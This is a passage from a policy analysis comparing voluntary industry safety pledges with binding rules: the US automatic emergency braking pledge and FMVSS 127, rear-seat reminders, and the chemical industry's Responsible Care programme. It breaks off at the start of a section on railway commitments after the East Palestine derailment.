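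Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash. It warns the driver and, if the driver does too little, applies the brakes. No single disaster led to the carmakers' promise. American police recorded about 2.1 million rear-end crashes in 2015, 2,225 of them fatal, and research had shown that the technology prevented many such crashes. In September 2015 NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, challenged the industry to make it standard. Ten carmakers agreed at once, and the two sides met repeatedly over the winter to settle the details.

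### What the 20 carmakers promised

The signatories sold more than 99% of new cars in the United States. According to an IIHS (2016) fact sheet, they would make automatic braking standard on "virtually all" vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds fully loaded by 1 September 2022. The deadline for heavier pickups and vans, up to 10,000 pounds, was September 2025. "Virtually all" meant 95% of what each company built.

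The carmakers also promised that their systems would perform well enough in tests IIHS was already running. IIHS drove cars at a stationary dummy car at 12 mph and 25 mph, and a system had to take at least 10 mph off the car's speed in either test, or at least 5 mph off in both. A car that still hit the dummy at 7 mph in the slower test and 20 mph in the faster one would meet this standard. The system also had to warn the driver in time, as judged by some of the criteria NHTSA used in its five-star safety ratings.

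Each company sent NHTSA a letter of commitment and agreed to report its progress every year to a public docket. NHTSA and IIHS would publish the results, with help from the magazine Consumer Reports. Companies that fell short faced no penalty.

NHTSA estimated that the agreement would make automatic braking standard three years sooner than a rule could, since it thought 2025 was the earliest realistic date for a rule to take effect. IIHS calculated that the earlier date would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries.

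### The yearly counts

In the first count NHTSA published, for the 2017 production year, Tesla had automatic braking on nearly all its cars, while Porsche and Jaguar Land Rover had it on none. For ten of the 20 companies, the table gives the percentage of light vehicles that met the promised standard in each production year, which ends on 31 August.

| Maker | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
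|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 56 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Honda | 30 | 61 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Nissan | 14 | 78 | 86 | 93 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Kia | 5 | 13 | 59 | 75 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
| Ford | 2 | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| General Motors | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Porsche | 0 | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |
| Mitsubishi | 3 | 6 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
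| Fiat Chrysler, later Stellantis | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |

Fifteen companies had reached 95% by August 2022, before the final production year began. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Kia, Maserati and Porsche reached it during that year, and IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) declared the promise kept.

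The promise had no interim targets, so companies could wait until the last two or three years, and several did. The published counts made waiting embarrassing. In IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), when half the signatories had finished and Fiat Chrysler stood at 14%, a Consumer Reports official demanded that the laggards, "especially Fiat Chrysler", explain how they would catch up. A year later, in Consumer Reports' *Joint IIHS-CR release*, the same official told Stellantis and GM to "pick up the pace". Stellantis went from 43% to 96% the following year.

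The companies counted their own cars, but a false count would have been risky because IIHS was crash-testing many of the same models for its ratings and Consumer Reports compiled its own list of which models came with the technology. The performance standard also kept some cars out of the count. By Consumer Reports' count, 62% of Jaguar Land Rover's 2019 models came with automatic braking as standard, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*. The company still scored zero until 2021 because it had not reported that its systems met the promised level.

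A company could stop reporting once it reached 95%, and some of the later figures for Tesla, BMW and others are old ones carried forward. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) reports that Honda passed 95% in 2021, then fell to 93% in 2022 because of parts shortages. The counts would have missed that drop if Honda had stopped reporting after it passed 95%.

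The other gap concerns heavy pickups. By 2023, IIHS was measuring the 2025 target across each company's combined production of light and heavy vehicles. GM already met the target that way, although only 6% of its heavier vehicles had automatic braking, compared with 78% of Ford's and 47% of Stellantis's. IIHS does not seem to have published a final count for the heavier vehicles since the September 2025 deadline.

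Carmakers might have done much of this without a promise. Honda already offered a form of automatic braking on many of its 2016 models, and by May 2016 Toyota was planning to fit it to 25 of its 30 models by the end of 2017, far sooner than the promise required. But when NHTSA earlier relied on its safety ratings alone to encourage stability control and reversing cameras, only about 70% of vehicles had them. About 90% of vehicles built in 2022 had automatic braking, which suggests that the promise had some effect beyond that of the ratings. It probably mattered most to the companies that were slowest at first. They had another reason to hurry after Congress ordered a binding rule in November 2021.

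### The objection that the standard was too weak

Two months before the deal, the consumer groups Consumer Watchdog, Public Citizen and the Center for Auto Safety formally asked NHTSA to require automatic braking on all light vehicles. On the day of the announcement, the Center's director, Clarence Ditlow, called the deal "inadequate, unenforceable and expensive" in *CAS Calls NHTSA-Auto Industry Secret Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Deal* (2016). He considered it expensive because companies could keep selling the brakes in costly option packages until 2022.

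The groups set out their case in a letter to NHTSA that May, which is on the website of the Center for Auto Safety (2016). Honda was already selling cars that could stop from 40 mph without hitting a stationary vehicle, while a system that met the promise might not stop a car travelling at 12 mph. The promise left out dynamic brake support, which adds force when a driver brakes too gently. A company whose brakes fell below the promised level would not have to issue a recall, and it could abandon the promise without telling the public. The groups noted that NHTSA's 2014 research had credited this kind of automatic braking with saving only about 40 lives a year, and argued that the promised version would save fewer.

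They also disputed the claim about speed. Anthony Foxx, the transportation secretary, had recently said that a rulemaking takes three to four years, and the carmakers had given themselves more than six. But Foxx's figure probably covered only writing a rule, and carmakers get several years to redesign their vehicles once a rule is final.

Ditlow called the deal "secret", which was partly fair. Carmakers, their trade associations, IIHS and officials from NHTSA and Transport Canada attended the main meetings. But NHTSA published minutes, and on 29 January 2016 it met separately with several consumer and safety groups. The list of those groups included Consumer Watchdog and Public Citizen but not the Center.

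The groups wrongly predicted that the low target would "freeze" the technology for a decade. By 2022, most companies' standard systems were earning the top rating in the IIHS test, and IIHS decided to drop the test from its awards because it no longer separated good systems from mediocre ones. The companies had gone well beyond their promise, partly because IIHS and Consumer Reports kept raising the standards they rewarded.

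The groups were right about the effect on the law. NHTSA missed its legal deadline for answering their request, and they sued in November 2016, as the Center for Auto Safety's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* (2016) describes. The agency refused the request in January 2017, in a notice in the Federal Register (2017). Evidence that a deal has forestalled a rule is usually circumstantial, but here NHTSA gave the carmakers' promise as one of its main reasons for refusing. It argued that the promise and the safety ratings together would bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule, and sooner. It added that it had found no market failure for a rule to correct, that other rules were more urgent, and that it could start work on a braking rule later if necessary.

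### The binding standard

NHTSA did not start a rulemaking on automatic braking until Congress required it to. The infrastructure law of November 2021 ordered the Department of Transportation to require automatic braking on all new passenger vehicles and to set a minimum performance standard. NHTSA proposed a rule in June 2023, received more than 1,000 comments, announced the final version in April 2024 and published it in May. The new standard is FMVSS 127.

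| | 2016 promise | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of vehicles | 95% of each company's production | All new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds |
| Test with a car ahead | Lose 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or 5 mph in both | No contact, at up to 50 mph if the driver does nothing and up to 62 mph if the driver brakes too gently |
| Test with a pedestrian dummy | None | No contact, by day and in the dark, at up to about 40 mph |
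| Top speed at which the system must work | None set | 90 mph for vehicles, 45 mph for pedestrians |
| Deadline | September 2022, or 2025 for heavier vehicles | September 2029, which NHTSA now proposes to move to 2031 |
| If a vehicle fails | Nothing | Recall |

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) explains why the agency no longer thought the promise was enough. Most deaths and injuries happen at speeds above 25 mph, which the promise did not cover. Only 16 of the 1,798 deadly rear-end crashes in 2019 that the agency tabulates by speed limit happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less. That year 6,272 pedestrians also died, and more than three quarters of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. Consumer groups had made much the same argument in 2016, but by 2024 the agency could add that the technology had matured.

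NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. It put the cost at $354 million a year, mostly for software, or roughly $24 a vehicle if Americans buy 15 million vehicles a year. About 5% of vehicles would need an extra radar. Most new cars already had some form of automatic braking, so these benefits would be in addition to whatever the promise had achieved.

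### The industry's challenge and the proposed delay

The companies that had kept the promise opposed the rule. In June 2024 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main carmakers' trade group, asked NHTSA to reconsider, as did Toyota, Volkswagen and the small sports-car maker Glickenhaus. NHTSA left the standard largely unchanged that November, which the Alliance's president called "a disastrous decision". On 17 January 2025 the Alliance asked a federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the rule. It argued that avoiding a collision at up to 62 mph was "practically impossible with available technology", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025).

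The court has not heard the argument. The Trump administration took office three days later and asked the court to pause the case so it could review the rule. The court agreed in February 2025, and the case was still on hold in April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving the large carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to meet its automatic emergency braking standard. The press release's title, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading, because the 2029 deadline stands until the agency has taken comments for 60 days and issued a final decision. NHTSA proposed the delay because, in preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. The agency has also invited comments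 on whether the standard is practicable and on the danger of cars braking for no reason, so it may be considering more than a delay.

Cathy Chase, president of the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the extension "an unnecessary delay". She pointed out that the 2024 rule had given companies more than five years to comply, with almost three still left, and that the department was meanwhile speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking. NHTSA's test results are a problem for her argument. In 2024 the agency found that many 2019 and 2020 models could repeatedly avoid a collision in its tests, but most cars seem to fail the hardest of the new tests. A car that brakes for no reason at 60 mph, with a lorry behind it, could also kill somebody. But the industry has had a reason to build cars that pass since 2021, and postponing the deadline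 whenever companies are behind weakens that reason.

### Whether a rule would have been slower

NHTSA's claim that the promise saved three years is fairly accurate. Congress ordered the rule in November 2021, and the original deadline was nearly eight years later. If NHTSA had started work when the consumer groups asked, in January 2016, and kept the same pace, its rule would have taken effect around the end of 2023. With the proposed two-year delay, it would have taken effect in late 2025. By this estimate, the promise was one to three years faster than a rule would have been.

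Heavy trucks offer a direct comparison because NHTSA chose rulemaking for them. In October 2015 it granted a request from safety groups to begin a rule on automatic braking for trucks and buses over 10,000 pounds, without obtaining an industry-wide promise like the one for cars. It didn't publish a proposal until 2023. In 2026, according to the law firm Sidley, the Transportation Department was planning to issue a supplementary proposal, so eleven years after the request truck makers still face no such requirement. Trucks are harder to stop and fewer companies were ready, though NHTSA could have moved faster if it had wanted to. Even so, the slow truck rule is a reason to doubt that refusing the car deal would have produced a quick car rule.

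The comparison is less useful for judging NHTSA's decision to accept the promise and also refuse to begin a rule. NHTSA could have accepted the 2022 date for basic systems and started on a standard for higher speeds and pedestrians at the same time. Nearly five years passed between its refusal and the order from Congress. Research would have taken some of that time anyway, since the technology for detecting pedestrians at night was poor in 2017. But if NHTSA had used even half of that time to work on the rule, the strong standard would be due about two years sooner.

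### Why the promise was easy to keep

The carmakers had promised a product, so people could count how many cars had it. Each company made the promise individually, so Toyota's progress could not obscure a lack of progress at Fiat Chrysler, and all had the same deadline. NHTSA and IIHS published an annual ranking that journalists could print without technical knowledge. Most of the signatories were already selling the technology, and the cost per unit fell as they sold more.

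The low standard, which consumer groups attacked in 2016, also helped the companies succeed. They could meet it with sensors that suppliers already offered, without having to handle pedestrians at night or motorway speeds. When NHTSA required the performance that would save most of the lives, the industry sued. The promise spread a good technology quickly, but the record contains no evidence that the same companies would have volunteered to meet FMVSS 127.

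### Reminders about children in the back seat

Every year children die of heatstroke in parked cars, most of them because a parent forgot they were there. In the United States, 53 died in 2018 and another 39 by early September 2019, according to *Carmakers agree to add rear seat reminders to prevent deaths*. Congress was then considering the Hot Cars Act, which would have required new cars to detect a person left in the back and raise an alarm.

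On 4 September 2019 the two main carmakers' associations promised that their members, who made 98% of the cars sold in the country, would put rear-seat reminders in essentially all new vehicles by the 2025 model year. "Essentially all" meant 95% of production, as in the braking promise, and *Leading Automakers' Commitment to Implement Rear Seat Reminder Systems* (2019) lets each company exclude some kinds of vehicle from the total. Tesla, which belonged to neither association, did not join. CBS News' *Carmakers to add alerts to prevent child heatstroke deaths* reports that the associations argued a regulation would take four to eight years.

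The agreement required cars to sound a noise and show a message after the driver switched them off (announced in *Helping to Combat Child Heatstroke*, PR Newswire). Consumer Reports' *Auto Industry Agrees to Put Rear Seat Reminder Systems* says it set no other performance requirement. GM had such a system on all its four-door vehicles from the 2019 model year. If somebody had opened a rear door shortly before or during the trip, the car chimed at the end and reminded the driver to look in the back seat.

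A system of this kind can't detect whether a child is in the car. It chimes for a baby or a bag of shopping, so a parent who hears it every day may stop noticing it. It does nothing more once the driver has walked away. It also can't help a child who climbs into an unlocked car alone and gets trapped. Roughly a quarter of the deaths happen this way.

Campaigners instead wanted cars that could detect a child. A small radar in the roof can pick up a sleeping baby's breathing, and the car can then sound its horn, flash its lights or message the parent's phone. Hyundai was already selling a simpler version in 2019, with an ultrasonic sensor that detected movement in the back. One safety advocate told The Japan Times (2019) that the carmakers' promise did not go far enough. Chimes cost almost nothing and could reach every model quickly, while radar was still new, and a chime might well save a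 tired parent's child. But the agreement did not commit companies to adding detection later.

It is hard to say whether carmakers kept their promise to fit rear-seat reminders, which was to take effect either in September 2024 or with the 2025 model year. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation published a progress report in 2024, but that is the industry's own account, and no outside body seems to publish a yearly percentage for each company, as IIHS did for automatic braking. Most companies probably did fit the reminders, because they are cheap and buyers can check for them in the showroom, but a company that quietly left them out of a third of its models would attract little attention.

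The 2021 infrastructure law that ordered the braking rule also gave the department two years to require a rear-seat alert. The law calls for a sound and a visual signal when the driver turns off the engine, but does not require the car to detect anybody. Congress had dropped the detection requirement in the Hot Cars Act and ordered roughly what the companies had promised in 2019. The companies' promise may have influenced this outcome by making a chime look like the reasonable compromise. Legislators may also have simply preferred a cheap requirement that nobody would fight.

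The rule was due in November 2023, and NHTSA does not seem to have issued it. The agency is also late with many other rules. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that 19 of the 57 rules Congress had ordered in three transport laws since 2012 were unfinished at the last official count, in December 2024. It also reports that the agency's staff fell from 790 in 2024 to 554 by January 2026. If most companies have fitted the chimes anyway, the missing rule makes little difference for now. It would mainly bind Tesla and stop other companies from dropping the feature. Requiring detection would take another act of Congress, or an agency willing to go further than the law requires.

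## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme after Bhopal

In the 1980s, after leaks at two plants owned by the American company Union Carbide, the chemical industry promised to run its plants more carefully and pollute less. This was harder to measure than the carmakers' promise to fit a device, because outsiders could count the cars that had it.

On the night of 2 December 1984, a toxic gas used to make pesticides escaped from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, and spread through the crowded neighbourhoods around it. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, estimate that it killed about 4,000 people, and other estimates are several times higher. Union Carbide made the same gas at its plant in Institute, West Virginia. The company improved its safeguards there after Bhopal, but in August 1985 a different chemical leaked from the plant and sent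 more than 100 people to hospital.

Chemical companies expected stricter laws, and their polling suggested that a careful company could not protect itself alone. In the early 1980s, Dow Canada found that people living within six kilometres of its plants had specific opinions about Dow, while people further away judged it by the industry as a whole (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, *Responsible Care*, 2004). An accident at a competitor's plant could therefore lead to new regulations for Dow.

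### From a one-page statement to six codes

The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979. By 1983 only about a dozen of its members had agreed to sign it. Lawyers for some of the others feared that, after an accident, a judge would use the statement to decide whether the company had been careful enough. After Bhopal, the association made signing a condition of membership. The *Responsible Care Management Framework* (2025), from Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, dates the programme to 1985.

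The Canadian association then wrote six codes of practice with 152 elements, covering a chemical from research to disposal. A panel of 12 unpaid outsiders, some of them environmental and labour advocates, reviewed six or seven drafts of each code. From 1994 the association had outsiders check whether members followed the codes.

The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, dealings with customers, and emergency planning with local communities. They specified what a company had to set up but let it choose its own targets. The pollution code, for example,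 required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

### What changes when a whole industry makes the promise

OpenAI made its promises to Canadian ministers, who could at least complain that the company had not kept them. Responsible Care was self-regulation that no government had negotiated. The chemical companies made their promises to the public and, more practically, to each other.

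The programme did not depend on one minister's attention, which is partly why it has lasted. According to Cefic, 64 national associations in nearly 70 economies have adopted it. It also applied to competitors, so a company that spent money on safety had less reason to fear being undercut by rivals that did not. Members of the Canadian association owned more than 90% of the country's chemical manufacturing capacity. The American association's roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, but well over 1,000 smaller firms did not belong.

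The disadvantage is that every member benefits from the industry's good name whether or not it helps to earn it. Suppose 100 companies join, and 60 of them install better valves and train their staff. The public cannot tell the companies apart, so it thinks better of all 100. The other 40 gain the same reputation by paying only their membership dues, and some of the 60 may then question whether to keep spending on safety. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, a report for an Australian research council, identified this as a central weakness of the programme and argued for a scheme in which government and outside groups would also take part.

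A trade association is also badly placed to punish its members, because they fund it and their executives sit on its board. If it expels a company, it loses any influence it had over that company's behaviour, and the public will still blame the whole industry for the next accident. Antitrust law further limits how far competitors may penalise one another. The Canadian association twice asked the federal Competition Bureau for its opinion of Responsible Care, and both opinions were favourable.

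### How the American association checked its members

At first the American association set no deadline for putting the codes into practice. Each member company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, a consultant tabulated the individual answers and the association saw only the totals. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 it had not expelled any member for ignoring the codes.

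The Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, tested one of the programme's easier requirements, that companies make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 it telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about them. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered all nine. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

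The association tightened its system slowly. From 1994 a member could ask for a review by a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team checked whether a company had a plan for, say, a chemical spill on a motorway, but not whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and could keep it private. By July 2000 about half the members had been through a review. In 1996 the board set a deadline of 31 December 1999 for members to carry out all the practices, and began telling one of its committees which companies were behind. In 2000 it decided to rank members on some parts of the codes and send the ranking to all members, but not to the public.

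Chemical distributors, who buy from manufacturers and sell to smaller customers, had a stricter but much less well-known programme. Their association required every member to undergo outside checks and expelled nine companies that refused an on-site review. Nash attributes the difference to pressure from suppliers. The manufacturers' own codes required them to check their distributors, so a distributor with a poor record could lose its suppliers, while a manufacturer with a poor record mostly risked embarrassment in front of other chief executives.

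The manufacturers' association decided in June 2002 to require outside certification from 2005. All members had to complete a first round by the end of 2007 and renew every three years. Academic criticism may have helped bring this about. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. Li and colleagues write that by 2002 the association had recognised that American regulation had caught up with its codes and companies were distancing themselves from the programme.

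Public involvement did not grow in the same way. The association abolished its Public Advisory Panel in 2000 and the panel's successor in 2006, according to *Environmental Ethics*, an essay by a former panel member, who concludes that self-regulation can achieve part of what regulation would, but not nearly enough.

### Whether members polluted less

Outsiders could test Responsible Care using data that companies had to report under a law the industry had not wanted. Congress passed that law, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, in 1986 in response to the leaks at Bhopal and Institute, West Virginia. It required companies to tell local emergency planners which dangerous chemicals they kept. Manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees that handled more than a set amount of a listed toxic chemical also had to report each year how much of it they had released.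 The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes these reports, plant by plant, in the Toxics Release Inventory.

King and Lenox used the inventory to follow 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is, since a pound of phosgene, a war gas, does more harm than a pound of methanol. They then estimated how much a plant would normally emit for its size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. This let them compare a large dye factory with other large dye factories.

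Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme, as were larger and better-known companies. Members improved no faster than non-members, and on some measures they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after joining, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test could not show much either way, because few companies joined or left during the period.

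The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and it improved faster after 1990 than before. The acceleration came from non-members, while members kept improving at about their old pace. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme turned the attention of campaigners and neighbours towards companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, and so looked dirtier than they were.

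Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied a larger set of 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001 and reached a harsher result. On average, plants owned by members emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Emissions across all the plants were falling by about 4% a year, so the gap equals roughly four years of progress.

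Members need to be compared with equivalent non-members because companies choose whether to join. An old plant near a town, with neighbours who complain, may join for the sake of the programme's good name, while a modern plant in the desert may not. If the old plant then cuts its emissions by 10% and the modern one by 20%, the programme may have had no effect, or it may have caused the old plant's whole cut. The comparison can also make the programme look more effective than it is, when companies that were going to clean up anyway join to get the credit.

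Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for something that made a company more likely to join but did not itself change pollution at the plant they were studying. They used, among other things, the circumstances of the company's other plants. If regulators in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there, membership becomes cheaper for Dow. If Dow then joins, all its plants become members, including those in Louisiana, but the pressure in New Jersey should not directly change emissions from the Louisiana plants. The method would fail if Dow copied its New Jersey equipment in Louisiana, but this would make the programme look better than it was, so it could not explain a finding against the programme.

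The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study, covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee. It found no average difference in most tests and an increase of 7% to 9% in several. The safest reading of the research up to 2001 is that joining did not make a company cleaner and may have made it somewhat worse. King and Lenox suspected that members may have relaxed because they felt protected by the programme's reputation.

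### Whether members had fewer accidents

The programme did better on accidents, the problem that prompted it. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, which companies had to report to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

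That estimate deserves some caution. In the raw figures, members had about 1.6 accidents a year per 100 plants, against 1.1 for non-members. The model in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, implies that members would have had 4.3 without the programme, nearly four times the non-members' rate. Members ran larger and more hazardous plants, so some gap is plausible, but this one is very large. The result was also only just statistically significant. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran paired members with similar non-members, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, about a fifth as large. Across roughly 1,000 member plants, even this smaller reduction would prevent about seven serious accidents a year, and they value the savings at $180 million.

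The same companies could have fewer accidents and more air pollution in the same years because they had more to gain from preventing accidents than from cutting pollution. An explosion kills a company's own workers, destroys its equipment and raises its insurance premiums, and managers can prevent some explosions just by being more careful. The programme gave them reasons to be, since chief executives signed the yearly reports and met their counterparts every quarter. Much of the pollution in the inventory was legal, and cutting it often meant rebuilding part of a plant, with little return to the company. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that self-regulation works best as a complement to regulation, and that the surrounding law largely determines what it can achieve. When the presidential commission on BP's 2010 oil spill recommended a similar programme for offshore drilling, no study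 had yet shown that Responsible Care reduced accidents.

The safety benefit also seems to have faded. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to 1995–2010 and found no significant difference in accidents between members and non-members. Early joiners may have gained the most, or the rest of the industry may have caught up. If it did, a likely reason is a binding OSHA rule that, from 1992, required every company with dangerous processes to do much of what the programme's process safety code described.

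Outside certification, which critics had wanted for years, made no measurable difference to accidents or emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members with non-members before and after 2005, using 1,136 plants, and found no significant change in the likelihood or severity of accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Certifiers examine a company's management practices, and a plant can document these well while still using old pollution controls. Certification may have had effects that these studies did not measure, such as on transport accidents.

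Responsible Care also affected how the government enforced the law. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned OSHA inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Planned inspections are those not prompted by an accident or a complaint. Inspecting members less was sensible if they were safer, but if that advantage had gone by the mid-1990s, they were benefiting from reputation alone. Canadian officials were also tempted to go easier on members, but membership did not guarantee compliance. Moffet and colleagues note that in 1995 Tioxide, a member in good standing, received the largest penalty that a court had imposed under federal environmental law.

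### The laws that came anyway

Both associations hoped the programme would forestall regulation. The Canadian association said so, and Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists avoiding government intervention among the American association's stated reasons. Michael Givel, whose work Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite, read confidential industry documents and concluded that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. That judgement seems too simple, because the programme probably prevented some accidents.

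Responsible Care did not prevent new federal regulation in the United States. Congress had already passed the right-to-know act before the American programme existed. In November 1990, a year after the programme's members ratified their codes, Congress amended the Clean Air Act. The amendments gave companies a general duty to prevent dangerous releases and created the Chemical Safety Board to investigate accidents. They also ordered two sets of rules, one from OSHA to protect workers and one from the EPA to protect people living nearby.

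| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | OSHA's process safety rule (1992) | EPA's risk management rule (1996) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Members of the trade association | Workplaces with listed chemicals above set amounts | Plants with listed chemicals above set amounts |
| Main duties | More than 100 management practices, at the company's own pace | Analyse hazards, train workers, maintain equipment, investigate near misses | Similar precautions, plus a worst-case estimate and an emergency plan |
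| Who checks | The company | Federal or state inspectors | Federal or state inspectors |
| What the public can see | Very little about any one plant | Inspection results | Much of the plan, including past accidents |
| Cost of a breach | Pressure from other members | Fines | Fines, and prosecution for knowing violations |

The voluntary programme started several years before the EPA's rule, but it was not obviously faster. Companies had to comply with the rule by June 1999, six months before the association's own deadline for putting all its codes into practice.

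The Canadian industry may have had more success. Moffet and colleagues think the association's early reporting of its members' emissions may have helped persuade Ottawa to design a national pollution register that was less intrusive than the American one. The association also lobbied against some of the new powers the government wanted in the Canadian Environmental Protection Act. It said that voluntary programmes need a government willing to regulate, but it increasingly cited its own programme as a reason not to regulate its members. Moffet and colleagues say the industry's precise influence is hard to discern.

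The American right-to-know act covered members and non-members alike, so King and Lenox had a comparison group and figures from before the programme began. Congress probably did not plan this benefit, and the act did not require anyone to pollute less. The accident studies similarly relied on reports that OSHA had made compulsory. King and Lenox write that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible". Anyone comparing how often OpenAI and its competitors refer users to the police would face the same difficulty.

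### The American rules in 2026

The OSHA and EPA rules are still in force, but the EPA has revised its rule several times. After an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people in 2013, the Obama administration strengthened the EPA's rule, publishing the new version a week before it left office in January 2017. The first Trump administration repealed several of the main additions in 2019. The Biden administration restored many of them in March 2024, including a requirement that a company hire an outside auditor after an accident. Companies have until May 2027 to comply with most of the 2024 additions.

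In February 2026 the EPA proposed to cut back the 2024 rule. The agency wants to remove duties that it considers duplicative or for which it lacks specific data showing fewer accidents, and expects companies to save $235 million to $242 million a year. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the change, still described it as a proposal in late September in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* (2026). The group counts more than 2,800 incidents that companies have reported since 2004 at plants under the rule, with 113 deaths and more than 20,000 people injured or seeking medical treatment. These figures do not show whether the 2024 additions would help, since most companies have not yet had to follow them.

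Every change of president since 2017 has brought an attempt to rewrite the 1996 rule, so formal rulemaking has given companies less certainty here than its defenders usually promise. But each attempt took the agency a year or more of public procedure, and the core of the rule has survived all of them.

A related rule on chemical spills into water has taken even longer. In 1990 Congress ordered the government to require emergency plans from facilities whose spills could do substantial harm, but the EPA did not finish the rule for hazardous chemicals until 2024. According to *EPA Spill Rule* (Carter, 2026), on 13 October 2026 the agency postponed the deadline for those plans from June 2027 to June 2030. The postponement takes effect on 14 December.

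## Railway companies' promises after the East Palestine derailment

The American rules that followed Bhopal mostly apply inside chemical plants. Once a tank car of chemicals leaves the plant by rail, the main safety regulator is the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), part of the Department of Transportation. On 3 February 2023, 38 cars of a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in the small town of East Palestine, Ohio, and some caught fire. Eleven of the derailed cars held hazardous materials, according to Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*.

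The train derailed after a wheel bearing overheated. At one trackside detector, the bearing was 103°F hotter than the air, which was not hot enough for Norfolk Southern's rules to require the crew to stop. At the next detector, about 19 miles on, it was 253°F hotter, and the alarm came too late to prevent the derailment.

Three days later the local fire chief, who was in command, had five tank cars of vinyl chloride blown open and their contents burned, for fear that the cars would explode. Vinyl chloride is a toxic gas used to make plastic, and the fire sent a black plume over the town. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, concluded in *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024) that the burn was unnecessary and that the chief had relied on incomplete and misleading information from Norfolk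 Southern's officials and contractors. *Decision to vent, burn toxic chemical in East Palestine lacked key info* (Marquette, 2024) reports that the chemical's manufacturer, OxyVinyls, saw no need for the burn, but nobody told the chief. Norfolk Southern answered that nothing had kept OxyVinyls from speaking up in the command centre (Los Angeles Times, *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio*, 2024).

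### The promise to join a near-miss system

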